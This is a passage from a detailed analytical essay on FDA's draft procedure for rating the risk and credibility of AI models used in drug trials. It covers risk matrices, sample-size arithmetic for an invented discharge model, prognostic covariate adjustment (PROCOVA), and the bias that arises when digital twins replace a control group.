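Cox also proved a theorem about when the ranking from a matrix can agree with a ranking by numbers, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for non-mathematicians. One condition is that a matrix with three risk levels must give the lowest rating to every cell in its lowest row and lowest column. Those cells include cases where one factor is almost zero, which makes the product almost zero however large the other factor is. FDA's rating of Drug B doesn't meet this condition, because FDA rated the risk as medium when influence was low and consequence was high.

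That may be deliberate caution, since FDA never says that model risk is a product of two numbers. A model with almost no influence on a serious decision gets a higher rating than it deserves, but a sponsor can't bring a life-and-death decision down to low risk just by pointing to a second source of evidence. The vial example shows how weak such a source can be.

Another of Cox's results may matter more for drug trials. Matrices perform worst when the two factors tend to move in opposite directions, and can then lead to decisions that are worse than random. Influence and consequence probably do tend to move this way, because sponsors usually keep other evidence in place where a mistake would be dangerous and let software act alone where a mistake would do little harm. If so, many real uses will combine a high rating with a low one, which are the combinations a matrix is least able to rank.

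One response is to give up matrices. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a matrix from a US military standard that ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order, and favours truly quantitative methods. Sponsors could sometimes follow this advice. A reviewer learns more from an estimate that 3 of 300 people would react at home than from the word "high". But a sponsor needs the rating before testing the model, to decide how thorough the testing should be, and a good estimate of that kind comes from the testing. Influence is even harder to measure, because the sponsor would need to know how often staff will catch the model's errors in a trial that hasn't started.

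FDA's matrix also has a more limited purpose than the ones Cox criticised. An organisation that uses a matrix to divide a safety budget among a hundred hazards may neglect the worst of them if the matrix ranks them wrongly. In FDA's procedure, a sponsor rates one use at a time, to start a discussion about how much evidence that use needs. A rating that is too low can still do harm, because the sponsor may test too little, but a reviewer has a chance to notice the error before the trial begins.

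### Who makes the first rating

FDA says that assessing model risk takes expertise and judgement from sponsors, other interested parties and the agency, but it doesn't say whose rating prevails if they disagree. In practice the sponsor rates the risk first, because the plan it brings to an early discussion should already contain the question of interest, the context of use, the model risk and its proposed tests.

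This gives the sponsor an incentive to aim for a low rating, since a higher one means more work. According to Pickering's *Risk matrices*, common uses of these tools include justifying a proposal and reassessing a risk to show that a control has reduced it. The Drug B rating is such a reassessment, because FDA arrives at medium only after counting the sample check. A company can start with the rating it wants and then choose a control that would justify it. The American Society of Hematology warned that whoever does the rating could manipulate the process to suit their priorities, and asked FDA to state who determines the risk and to provide for documentation of the assessment.

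FDA's main safeguard is early discussion. The agency "strongly encourages" sponsors to talk to it before they carry out their plans, and it expects to give feedback on both the risk rating and the proposed tests. A sponsor that skips this discussion risks finishing the trial before learning that FDA considers the evidence too weak for the model's risk. This is a good reason not to underrate the risk of a model whose results will go into a marketing application.

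The reason is weaker when FDA is unlikely to check the rating. FDA notes that companies monitoring side effects after approval generally keep certain documents on file and produce them on request, for example during an inspection. These companies may complete all seven steps without consulting FDA, so their first rating may never be revised.

Written reasons would help in either situation. The matrix is most useful as an aid to judgement, and when it is used this way, the reasons matter more than the cell in which the model ends up. Two people who argue only about whether a model is "risky" may never find out why they disagree. The two assessors of the Drug A trial would see from their separate ratings that they agree on the consequence and differ only on the influence. They could then ask what information the physician has about the reaction that the model doesn't, and the answer might resolve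 the disagreement.

### What commenters wanted from step 3

Several other groups asked FDA to make the rating more predictable. The Critical Path Institute, a nonprofit that works on methods for drug development, wanted FDA to clarify the matrix, according to Al-Faruque. The drug-industry group PhRMA supported the general approach but proposed its own seven-step version, which would explain more clearly how FDA will assess model risk. It also suggested that FDA focus its discussions with companies on complex, high-risk models and share what it learns to keep its decisions consistent.

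CHPA, the group for over-the-counter medicines, suggested that the decision tree it requested could start from one that the American Association for the Advancement of Science has published on the responsible use of AI. A tree would probably make ratings more consistent, because two assessors who give the same answers reach the same result, but it wouldn't necessarily make the ratings more accurate. A tree that sorts uses into low, medium and high also turns quantities into categories, so everyone who followed it could make the same mistake.

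ACRO preferred precedents and asked FDA to publish anonymised examples of how to think about model risk, taken from submissions the agency has already received. More generally, it asked FDA to include examples of both failed and successful models. It also wanted the final guidance to cite a 2020 paper by Kuemmel and colleagues on how a credibility framework could apply to simulations of a drug's movement through the body. ACRO regards that framework as a relevant source for FDA's own.

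Real cases would address the missing scale better than more definitions would. FDA has hundreds of AI submissions on file, so it should have plenty to choose from. The most useful cases would be those where the sponsor and FDA first gave different ratings, because they would show which facts changed someone's mind.

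## How the risk rating sets the evidence required

Once the model has a risk rating, the sponsor writes a credibility assessment plan, which is step 4 of FDA's procedure. The plan describes the model, the tests it will go through, and the results that would be good enough.

FDA may request minimal information for some low-risk models, and everything on its list and more for high-risk ones. It also wants high-risk models to meet stricter acceptance criteria, which are the results a model must achieve in testing. FDA gives no numbers for these criteria, so the sponsor has to propose its own and defend them.

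### What the plan contains

The plan starts with the model's inputs, outputs, architecture and parameters, and the reasons for choosing this type of model. If the developers began with a model already trained for another purpose, the sponsor also has to state which data that model was trained on.

Next, the sponsor describes the training data, the tuning data, which developers use to choose between trained versions, and the test data, which they use only to measure how well the finished model performs. For each set, the sponsor explains how it collected, processed and labelled the records. Labels can be inconsistent when the records come from several trials. If one trial of Drug A counted only reactions that needed treatment and another counted every mild case, the model's "probability of a reaction" would have no clear meaning.

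The test data should be independent of the training and tuning data, and FDA suggests taking them from a different clinical trial or health care system. If developers try 40 versions of a model on the same 500 records and report the best result, part of that version's lead is luck, and it probably won't do as well in a new trial. A sponsor that reuses any data has to explain why that was appropriate.

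FDA lists many performance measures, including sensitivity (the share of people who will have the reaction that the model flags), specificity (the share of the others that it does not flag) and predictive values (how often a "high risk" or "low risk" label is right). It asks for a confidence interval with every estimate. In the invented Drug A figures from earlier, 25 of 500 participants have the reaction, and with a threshold of 2 percent the model flags 22 of them. Its sensitivity is therefore 88 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 69 to 97 percent, because the estimate depends on only those 25 participants.

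Individual predictions are also uncertain, and FDA suggests that repeating the measurements may help to estimate this uncertainty. If two blood samples from the same participant give predicted risks of 1.5 and 2.5 percent, whether that person goes home depends on which sample the laboratory used. Finally, the sponsor lists the limitations of its approach, including possible biases such as a shortage of older people in the training data.

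### What depends on the context of use

In *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, Yang (2026), who works at the drug company AbbVie, lists four questions to ask about any model that predicts patients' outcomes. Do today's patients resemble those in the training data? Does the analysis address the treatment effect the trial is meant to estimate? Do errors build up when one generated result is used to produce another? Are the data traceable and fit for the purpose? Yang argues that the same questions apply to internal decisions and regulatory submissions, and that only the required strength of the answers changes. But a different use can also change which of the model's errors the sponsor should measure.

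Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, would be a bad measure of a model used to decide which participants to discharge in the Drug A trial. A useless model that rated everyone low risk would be correct for 475 of the 500 participants, an accuracy of 95 percent. Using the sponsor's model with its threshold of 2 percent, the trial sends home 300 participants, 297 of them correctly, and keeps 200 in hospital, only 22 of them correctly. The sponsor's model has an accuracy of 64 percent, but it's clearly better for this purpose because only 3 of the 25 people who will have the reaction go home, instead of all 25.

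*Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* argues that standard accuracy measures are deficient unless they account for a device's benefits and risks. A follow-up, *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models*, notes that such a measure needs numbers for the likelihood and severity of harm. These numbers are hard to agree on, but a sponsor can at least work out what trade-off its threshold implies. In the invented figures, raising the threshold from 2 to 5 percent avoids 96 unnecessary hospital stays but leads to 4 more reactions away from the hospital. The lower threshold is therefore better if one such reaction is worse than 24 unnecessary stays, as most people would probably think when the reaction can be fatal.

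The use also determines whether the predicted probabilities must be accurate. If staff send home patients whose predicted risk is below 2 percent, a model that predicts half of each patient's true risk would lead them to send home patients whose true risk is just under 4 percent. If staff only use the predictions to decide whom to check first, halving every prediction makes no difference because the order stays the same.

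Test data that suit one use of a model may not suit another. For example, records from a trial that excluded people with poor kidney function could support using the model in a new trial with the same exclusion, but not in one that admits those patients.

If a person works with the model, FDA wants the sponsor to evaluate "the performance of the human-AI team", not just the model. Suppose the study physician may overrule the Drug A model in either direction. The model flags 22 of the 25 people who will have the reaction, but the physician sends 2 of those 22 home because they look well. The team then sends home 5 people who will have the reaction, compared with 3 for the model alone. Only a test that records the physicians' final decisions would show this. It's less clear how the result of this test should affect the risk rating. The drug-industry group PhRMA asked FDA how human review affects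 the rating, and *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* lists this among the questions the draft leaves open.

A sponsor with two uses for one model may not need to run two sets of tests. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* applies V&V 40, the engineering standard that FDA drew on, to a simulation with two contexts of use. The consequence of a wrong decision was medium in both, but the simulation's influence was high in one and medium in the other. The engineers tested for both uses at the more rigorous level, then set the acceptance criterion for each comparison according to the risk of that use. This was a physics simulation of a device, not an AI model, but a drug sponsor could do the same.

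### How many participants the Drug A model needs

FDA doesn't say how low the risk of a reaction must be before participants in the Drug A trial can go home. Suppose the sponsor and FDA agree that the true reaction rate among participants the model classifies as low risk must be below 1 percent. The sponsor runs the model on people who all stayed in hospital, where staff recorded every reaction, and finds no reactions in the low-risk group.

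How large does that group have to be? If the true reaction rate is p, the chance of seeing no reactions among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95 percent confidence, the sponsor needs a group large enough that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a limit of 1 percent, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, which is about 298.1, so the sponsor has to observe 299 low-risk participants with no reactions. The model classifies only 300 of every 500 participants as low risk, so the sponsor needs test data on about 500 people in all.

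The model in the invented example would fail this test. Of the 300 participants it rated low-risk, 3 had the reaction, a rate of 1 percent, but with so few reactions the sponsor could rule out only rates above about 2.6 percent.

A fairly safe model could also fail. If its true rate is 0.5 percent, half the limit, the chance of seeing no reactions among 299 people is only 22 percent. The sponsor may therefore prefer a larger test that allows one reaction, which would need 473 low-risk participants to rule out a rate of 1 percent. The sponsor should choose the number of participants before the test, because adding participants until the result looks good raises the chance of passing an unsafe model.

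Finding suitable data could be harder than the arithmetic. Everyone in the earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours, so their reactions were recorded, but the developers probably needed those records to build the model. The sponsor could reserve the data from one earlier trial for testing. Otherwise, it might have to run the model in the new trial without acting on its output, and still keep everyone in hospital. The participants in the test must also resemble those who will go home, so a careful reviewer would not accept a group of 299 healthy young volunteers, even though it would satisfy the formula.

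### The same model for phone calls

Now suppose all participants stay in hospital for the full 24 hours, and the sponsor uses the model only to schedule extra phone calls after they leave. Everyone gets a routine call, and nurses can add a call for anyone they're worried about. A wrong prediction leads to an unnecessary call or a missed extra one. The consequence and the model's influence are both low, so the model risk is low.

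For this use, it may be enough to show that the low-risk group has a lower reaction rate than the 5 percent among all participants in the invented trial. With a limit of 5 percent, the formula requires only 59 low-risk participants with no reactions. FDA might also ask for little more than a short description of the model.

The sponsor couldn't later use this evidence to justify sending people home early. A test with no reactions among 59 people is compatible with a true rate of almost 5 percent, and at that rate nearly 15 of every 300 people sent home would have the reaction.

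### Carrying out the plan and reporting the results

FDA says little about step 5, in which the sponsor carries out the plan. In *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes*, Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues (2026) recommend using software to separate training and test data so that nobody can mix them by accident. They also recommend removing from the inputs any information that staff would not have had before randomisation, and saving the model's predictions before comparing them with the outcomes. They suggest asking FDA for feedback once the plan exists but before the work starts, because later changes are harder to make.

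In step 6, the sponsor writes a credibility assessment report. It includes the question of interest, context of use, risk rating and plan from the first four steps, together with the test results and any deviations from the plan.

A small deviation from the test plan can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the sponsor of Drug A planned to test the model on 300 low-risk participants and found one reaction, but excluded that participant because the laboratory had received the blood sample late. The remaining 299 had no reactions, so the model passes. The exclusion may be reasonable, but a reviewer would want to know whether the sponsor had planned it and whether it also excluded other participants whose samples were late.

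Sponsors may include the report in a regulatory submission or meeting package, or keep it on file and provide it to FDA on request, for instance during an inspection. FDA wants sponsors to discuss the choice during early consultation. Drug A's sponsor has good reason to settle this before the trial, because an error could kill someone before any marketing application exists. For the phone calls, keeping the report on file seems more appropriate.

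### When the evidence falls short

In step 7, the sponsor or FDA may conclude that the evidence isn't strong enough for the model's risk. FDA gives five options for this situation. The Drug A examples below are invented.

| Option | Possible action for Drug A | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Add other types of evidence | Measure a blood marker two hours after the dose and keep anyone with a high level in hospital | The model's influence |
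| Test more rigorously or add development data | Test the model on another trial, or retrain it with more records from older people | The evidence or the model |
| Add controls to reduce the risk | House discharged participants next to the hospital | The protection against harm |
| Change the modelling approach | Build a different type of model | The model |
| Reject or revise the context of use | Keep everyone in hospital and use the predictions only for phone calls | The use |

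A sponsor can sometimes solve a credibility problem without changing the model. It can add other evidence, so that the decision depends less on the model, or revise the context of use, so that the model informs a different decision. Controls may also leave the model unchanged, though FDA doesn't explain which controls it means or how much they count.

Once the developers have used the test results to retrain or replace the model, those data are no longer independent, so the sponsor needs a new test group. Even with a new group each time, repeated attempts make it more likely that a model will pass by chance. If the true reaction rate is 1 percent, a model has about a 5 percent chance of passing the test with 299 people. If the sponsor tries five such models on separate groups, the chance that at least one passes is about 22 percent. A reviewer should therefore ask how many versions failed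 before the one that passed.

### Published applications

When FDA released the draft, it said the approach was consistent with how its staff had been reviewing applications with AI components. However, most of the published examples are illustrative or retrospective. Yang places five uses of patient-prediction models on FDA's risk matrix but calls the positions illustrative. A guide from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, *FDA AI Credibility Assessment in Drug Development* (2026), includes a hypothetical manufacturing scenario from the company Ark Biotech.

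Smith and colleagues work through all seven steps in a fuller example. Three of the four work at Unlearn.AI, which develops prediction models for trials, and the fourth, Tala Fakhouri, was formerly FDA's contact for the draft. Their model predicts how each participant would fare on the control treatment, so that the trial may need fewer people. The question of interest is whether a smaller trial would still have adequate power.

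Smith and colleagues rate the consequence of a wrong answer as low, because an underpowered trial might miss a real effect but wouldn't endanger participants or make an ineffective drug look effective. They rate the model's influence as anything from low to high, depending on how many participants the sponsor wants to cut. The low consequence rating is open to dispute, because patients also lose out if a trial misses an effective drug.

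The usefulness of the predictions here depends on how closely they correlate with the actual outcomes, because the square of the correlation is roughly the share of the variance that the predictions remove. Smith and colleagues say that the accuracy of the predictions is irrelevant for this use. Doubling every prediction, for example, would not change the estimated treatment effect or its precision. Doubling the Drug A model's predictions, however, could keep dozens of people in hospital unnecessarily.

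The example uses an existing model of Alzheimer's disease. Its developers had tested it on a completed phase 2 trial with 453 participants and on the control groups of three older trials excluded from the training data. On a common rating scale for dementia, the predictions reduced the variance at 18 months by 15.9 percent in the phase 2 trial, and by 14.0 and 9.5 percent in the two older trials that lasted that long. Smith and colleagues then considered a hypothetical phase 3 trial with 1,000 participants and 90 percent power. They cautiously reduced the sample size by 10 percent, to 900 participants. Even if the predictions were worthless, the trial would still have more than 86 percent power.

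This is a sensible way to set the size of a cut, but the evidence has gaps. In the hypothetical trial, the drug also has to succeed on a second main endpoint, a test of cognition. The predictions reduced the variance on that endpoint at 18 months by only 4.5 percent in the phase 2 trial. If the endpoint also needs 1,000 participants for 90 percent power without the model, a trial with 900 participants that uses the model would have about 88 percent power. The loss of power is small, but the model's result on the cognition test doesn't support a 10 percent cut.

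The published results also lack the confidence intervals that FDA asks for. The largest reduction on the cognition test, 30.9 percent at 12 months, came from the smallest group, with 46 participants. A rough 95 percent interval runs from 10 to 53 percent. Smith and colleagues warn that small groups may be uninformative. They also acknowledge that their example predates FDA's draft and that the idea of using the model to shrink a future trial came only after the model was complete. The example therefore shows how a sponsor could reason from existing results, but not how the procedure works when followed from the start.

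The other example with real data dates from 2022, when FDA authorised the anti-inflammatory drug anakinra for some hospital patients with COVID-19 who were likely to have a high level of suPAR, a protein in the blood. No approved suPAR test was available in the United States, so FDA needed a way to identify these patients from other information. *Scoping review of the role of pharmacometrics in model-informed drug development* recasts this as a question of interest: can baseline characteristics identify people with a suPAR level of at least 6 ng/ml?

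The modellers applied machine learning to data from the SAVE-MORE trial and checked the result on data from the SAVE trial. They chose a cutoff that found as many of these patients as possible while keeping the positive predictive value at 0.95 or higher, meaning that at most 1 in 20 selected patients should have had a lower level. *Anakinra authorized to treat severe coronavirus disease 2019*, a critique of the decision, describes the final rule, which needed no software. A patient had to meet at least three of eight criteria, such as being 75 or older, having smoked, or having severe pneumonia.

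IntuitionLabs notes that the rule had low sensitivity, so it could miss patients who might have benefited. FDA's priority was to avoid treating people without a high suPAR level, whereas the sponsor of Drug A would worry most about the people its model fails to flag. The same cutoff method would be dangerous for Drug A because it limits false alarms but sets no minimum for the share of reactions the model must detect.

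*Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* (2026) applies FDA's procedure to trials in which every participant receives the new drug and a model predicts how they would have fared without it. The size of the predictions matters again in such trials, because any systematic error in the predictions directly biases the drug's estimated effect.

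## One prediction model used in design, in analysis and in place of a control group

A prognostic score is a model's prediction of how a participant would fare on the control treatment, based on data collected before treatment. A sponsor can use the same model to make the analysis of a randomised trial more precise, to justify enrolling fewer people, or to replace the control group. The consequences of the model's errors differ greatly between these uses.

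Suppose a sponsor is testing a dementia drug. The endpoint is the number of points by which a participant worsens on a rating scale over 18 months. Its standard deviation is 10 points, and the sponsor hopes the drug will reduce the average worsening by 3 points. A developer has trained a model on data from past patients who did not receive the drug, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with how much such patients actually worsened.

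Much of the published work on these uses comes from Unlearn.AI, which sells such models. Anyone can check its proofs, but the company has a commercial reason to choose examples and comparisons in which its models do well. Regulators' opinions are therefore useful as a second view.

### Adjusting the analysis of a randomised trial

When the number of participants is fixed, the question of interest is whether the drug reduces the worsening. The model's role is to give the statisticians one extra number for each participant, the prognostic score. The model's scope is small, because the answer depends mainly on the actual outcomes of the two randomised groups.

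The statisticians use the score for covariate adjustment, which means using participants' characteristics at the start of a trial to make the estimated treatment effect more precise. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, but in any one trial the treated group may happen to include more people who were going to worsen quickly. Adjustment corrects for this. In its simplest form, the estimate is

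adjusted effect = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − b(M̄₁ − M̄₀)

where Ȳ₁ and Ȳ₀ are the average outcomes in the treated and control groups, M̄₁ and M̄₀ are their average prognostic scores, and b is the slope relating score to outcome in the trial's own data. Suppose the treated group worsens by 6 points and the control group by 8, a difference of 2 points in the drug's favour. The model had predicted 8.5 points for the treated group and 7.5 for the control group, so the treated group started at a disadvantage. If b is 0.8, the adjustment adds 0.8 points, and the estimated benefit becomes 2.8.

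A poor model does not bias this estimate. The score uses only data from before randomisation, so any difference between M̄₁ and M̄₀ is due to chance, and the corrections average to zero over many trials. If the model predicts 1.5 points too much worsening for everyone, both averages rise by 1.5 and their difference stays the same. If its predictions are no better than random numbers, b is close to zero and the estimate barely changes.

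*Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (Schuler, Walsh and colleagues, 2020) proves that in large trials this holds for any prognostic model. It also proves that no other reasonable method using the same characteristics is more precise if the drug helps everyone equally and the score equals each participant's expected outcome on the control treatment. No real model predicts those expected outcomes exactly, but an imperfect one still gives part of the benefit.

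Adjusting for the score multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by roughly 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between score and outcome. For the dementia drug, the factor is 0.75. A trial with 234 people per group has 90 percent power without the adjustment and about 96 percent with it. If the score is uncorrelated with the outcome, the power stays at about 90 percent.

Unlearn calls its version of the method PROCOVA, short for prognostic covariate adjustment. Its co-founder Aaron Smith wrote in *How Unlearn Boosts Trial Power Using the FDA's AI Framework* (2025) that PROCOVA adds no statistical risk because an extra covariate of this kind "cannot inflate the type I error rate". That is nearly right. In its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), the European regulator EMA accepted that control of type I error does not depend on how well the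 model performs, but pointed out two situations that need care.

In a small trial, the usual large-sample approximation makes it too easy to declare a drug effective, so EMA recommended a slightly stricter test based on the t-distribution. Another problem can occur when the groups are of unequal size. The developers train the model on untreated patients, so it may predict outcomes better in the control group than in the treated group, leaving different amounts of unexplained variation in each. With unequal groups, this difference can raise the type I error unless the statisticians use a method that allows for it. Both problems have standard solutions and can arise without AI.

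A mistake in handling the data, such as adding a blood test from week 4 to the model's inputs, could do more damage. The drug may already have changed the test result by then, so the difference between the groups' average scores would no longer be due to chance alone. If the drug slows the disease and improves the blood test, the model will predict less worsening for the treated group, and the adjustment will remove part of the real benefit. If the drug changes the blood test but not the disease, the adjustment can make it look as if the drug has a benefit when it does not. EMA also requires the score's definition to be independent of the trial's data, so the developers cannot retrain the model after seeing the outcomes.

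The consequence of a wrong answer is high in a pivotal trial, because the question is whether the drug works. The model's influence is low, because the randomised comparison would be valid without it. On FDA's matrix, this combination gives medium risk, as with the Drug B vials. A low rating seems more sensible here, provided the sponsor can show that it fixed the model in advance and used only data from before randomisation.

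### What the score added in practice

A score has to improve on what statisticians can already achieve by adjusting for simple characteristics, such as a participant's age and test results at the start of the trial. Schuler and colleagues tested this in simulated trials with 500 participants. In their baseline scenario, adjusting for ten simple characteristics reduced the mean squared error of the estimated effect from 0.076 to 0.051, and adding the score reduced it to 0.017. The score helped because the outcome depended on the characteristics in a nonlinear way that the ordinary adjustment could not capture, and it added nothing in a scenario where the relationship was linear.

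The score also barely reduced the error, from 0.050 to 0.049, when the developers' historical patients had different characteristics from the trial's participants. This mismatch makes a prediction model dangerous in other uses, but here the trial only missed a possible improvement.

The gain was much smaller in a real trial. Schuler and colleagues reanalysed a study of DHA, an omega-3 fatty acid, in 402 people with Alzheimer's disease. They trained a model on 6,919 historical patients to predict how much each participant's cognitive score would worsen over 18 months. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect was ±2.02 points without adjustment, ±1.72 with adjustment for 37 characteristics, and ±1.69 once they added the prognostic score. Adjusting for the 37 characteristics alone reduced the variance by about 27 percent, and adding the score brought the reduction to 30 percent. DHA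 showed no significant benefit in any analysis.

This comparison slightly understates the score's value, because few trials adjust for as many as 37 characteristics, and the score can condense them into one number. But Schuler and colleagues also found that a single item, the comprehension part of the baseline cognitive test, had a correlation of 0.39 with the outcome in the historical data. The model's correlation was 0.44. The squared correlations are about 15 and 19 percent, so most of the model's benefit was available from one test result that staff would have collected anyway.

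The reanalysis also left out patients who had dropped out of the study, which EMA said would be unacceptable for regulatory purposes. EMA still regarded the results as supporting the method, because they showed that variance can be reduced with real data.

### Planning a smaller trial

A sponsor can use the extra precision to enrol fewer people rather than to gain power. The question of interest is then how many participants the trial needs for 90 percent power. The model's role is to supply the expected correlation, and after the trial the statisticians use its scores for the adjustment. The scope depends on what other evidence supports the sample size, such as tests of the model on several earlier trials.

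The number needed in each group is

n = 2(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)²σ²(1 − ρ²) / δ²

which is the usual sample-size formula multiplied by 1 − ρ². For the dementia drug, δ/σ is 0.3. With a two-sided type I error of 5 percent and 90 percent power, the sponsor needs 234 people per group without the score and 176 with it, if the correlation is 0.5. That is 116 fewer people in all.

The correlation may be lower in the new trial than in the historical data. If it is 0.3, the power is about 84 percent. If it is 0, the power is about 80 percent, and the trial is twice as likely to miss a real effect as the sponsor intended. The type I error rate, which is the chance of declaring a useless drug effective, doesn't change, because the trial is still randomised and the sponsor chose its size before seeing any outcomes.

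The danger grows quickly with the size of the cut. The table gives the approximate power for several choices.

| Correlation the sponsor assumes | People per group | Power if the true correlation is 0.5 | Power if it is 0.3 | Power if it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 234 | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 219 | 95% | 91% | 88% |
| 0.45 | 187 | 92% | 86% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 176 | 90% | 84% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 85 | 62% | 54% | 50% |

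A correlation of 0.8 would be exceptional. According to Schuler and colleagues, biostatisticians generally expect a good prognostic model to explain 10 to 30 percent of the variance, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.32 to 0.55, so the assumed 0.5 is fairly optimistic. In the Alzheimer's example from Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues, the reductions in variance on the dementia scale at 18 months correspond to correlations of 0.31 to 0.40.

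Unlearn's procedure deals with this by multiplying the expected correlation by a deflation factor, λ. Unlearn used 0.9 in its example for EMA, which noted that the company gave no clear reason for the choice. Unlearn then proposed, as rules of thumb, that the factor can be close to 1 if the developers tested the model extensively on outside data, but should be lower, perhaps 0.5, if they built and tested it on the same data. For the dementia drug, a factor of 0.9 reduces the expected correlation to 0.45, and the trial needs 187 people per group. A factor of 0.5 reduces the correlation to 0.25, and the trial needs 219 per group, so most of the reduction in trial size is lost.

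EMA considered these factors useful but insufficient, and advised sponsors to check how power changes under a range of assumptions. It also rejected Unlearn's proposal for trials that must succeed on two endpoints, which was to calculate a sample size for each and use the larger. If the results are independent, a trial with 90 percent power on each endpoint has only 81 percent power to succeed on both.

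Smith and colleagues rated the consequence of a wrong answer in this use as low. But apart from the risk of missing an effective drug, a smaller trial gives less information about safety, even if the model performs exactly as expected. EMA pointed out that a trial often has to be large enough to assess safety as well as efficacy. Suppose the dementia drug causes a serious side effect in 1 of every 200 people. The chance of seeing at least one case is about 69 percent among 234 treated participants and 59 percent among 176.

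A medium rating therefore seems reasonable for the cut from 234 to 176 people per group. The influence is substantial because the expected correlation is the only reason for enrolling 58 fewer people in each group. The consequence is between low and medium. For a cut to 85, the influence would be high. A sponsor can limit the influence by cutting less than the formula allows.

### What the regulators accepted

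In September 2022, EMA qualified PROCOVA for phase 2 and 3 randomised trials with continuous outcomes, such as scores on a rating scale. It accepted the adjustment as a valid primary analysis and agreed that a sponsor may "in principle" use the expected gain to reduce the sample size, if the calculation allows for uncertainty and the trial is still large enough for its other purposes.

EMA declined to qualify any formal procedure for developing the prognostic model. It said that nobody could foresee whether developers would succeed for every disease, and that changes in treatment could make past outcomes a poor guide to future ones. EMA therefore approved the part of the method whose validity does not depend on the model, and left each sponsor to show that its own model is good enough to bring a benefit.

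A sponsor also has to justify using PROCOVA instead of ordinary covariate adjustment. EMA identified as one drawback that the score's internal weights are fixed before the trial. Ordinary adjustment estimates a separate weight for each characteristic from the trial's own data, so it can adapt if the new participants differ from the historical patients. It could therefore perform better than the score in some cases.

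The opinion covers scores from any kind of model, including an ordinary linear one, and EMA said that it did not intend to single out PROCOVA as the method to use. Unlearn was therefore generous in announcing the opinion as the first time that a regulator had formally supported a machine-learning method for making pivotal trials smaller.

The American position is similar but less formal. FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) states that adjustment with a linear model is valid even when the model does not accurately describe how the characteristics relate to the outcome. It allows sponsors to base the sample size on adjusted or unadjusted methods, but notes that the unadjusted calculation will often give a more conservative sample size. It does not address machine-learning methods for covariate adjustment.

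Unlearn asked FDA to review PROCOVA under ISTAND, a pilot programme for new kinds of drug development tools. FDA declined because its guidance on covariates already covered the method, according to *US FDA comments on Unlearn's PROCOVA methodology* (Fisher, 2024), a post on the company's website that reproduces the agency's comments. FDA wrote that PROCOVA "does not appear to deviate from our guidance". It added that the method "may or may not" be more precise than a traditional adjustment, and that a power calculation could be optimistic if the correlation is lower in the new trial.

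The guidance leaves out machine learning but can cover a score produced by machine learning, probably because the learning takes place before the trial, on separate data. In the trial itself, the score is a number recorded at the start, like age or weight, and the analysis is an ordinary linear regression. FDA would probably take a different view of an algorithm that learned from the trial's own outcomes while estimating the effect.

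### Replacing the control group

In a single-arm trial, where everyone receives the new drug, the question of interest is again whether the drug reduces the worsening. But the model's role is now to provide a model-based control, in which predicted outcomes replace those of an actual control group. Its scope is half of the comparison, because nothing else in the trial indicates how these participants would have done without the drug.

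Companies often call such predictions "digital twins". *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials*, by five Unlearn researchers, defines a digital twin as a model that comprehensively predicts a patient's future outcomes under a stated standard of care. The statisticians subtract each participant's predicted outcome from the actual one and average the differences:

estimated effect = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Mᵢ)

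where n is the number of treated participants, and Yᵢ and Mᵢ are a participant's actual and predicted outcomes. Unlike the randomised analysis, this formula has no second group in which the same prediction errors occur, so there is nothing to cancel them.

If the model is correct, the variance of a single-arm trial's estimate is σ²(1 − ρ²)/n, and the trial needs only a quarter as many participants as a randomised trial with the same precision. The number halves because there is no control group, and halves again because random variation among controls no longer adds to the uncertainty. For the dementia drug, the trial would need 88 people instead of 352. Patients may also prefer a single-arm trial because nobody receives a placebo, and in a rare disease there may be too few patients for two groups.

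Suppose the drug does nothing and participants worsen by 8 points on average, but the model predicts 9.5 points. In a randomised trial, both groups would do 1.5 points better than predicted, so the difference between them would be zero. In the single-arm trial, the sponsor would attribute the same 1.5-point difference from the prediction entirely to the drug.

An error of 1.5 points is 0.15σ. With 176 treated participants and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is σ√(0.75/176), or about 0.065σ, so the bias is 2.3 standard errors. The sponsor declares the drug effective if the estimated benefit is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, which should happen by chance in 2.5 percent of trials of a useless drug. The actual probability is

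P(Z > 1.96 − 2.30) ≈ 0.63

where Z is a standard normal variable. The sponsor would declare a useless drug effective about 63 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes that the drug has no effect, that the average prediction is off by exactly 0.15σ in the drug's favour, and that the estimate follows a normal curve. It also assumes that the sponsor tests the result without allowing for uncertainty about the model. The next table applies the same assumptions to other errors.

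| Error in the average prediction | False positives in a randomised trial with adjustment | Single-arm trial, 88 people | Single-arm trial, 176 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 points | 2.5% | 8% | 12% |
| 1 point | 2.5% | 19% | 33% |
| 1.5 points | 2.5% | 37% | 63% |
| 2 points | 2.5% | 58% | 87% |

Enrolling more people makes the problem worse. A larger trial has a smaller standard error, so the model's bias is more likely to produce a false positive. A higher correlation can have the same effect. If the correlation were 0.8 and the bias still 1.5 points, the chance of a false positive with 176 people would rise to about 91 percent. Correlation measures how well a model predicts the relative differences between patients, so a constant error in every prediction doesn't change it. The test that matters most for planning a smaller trial therefore provides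 little reassurance when the model replaces a control group.

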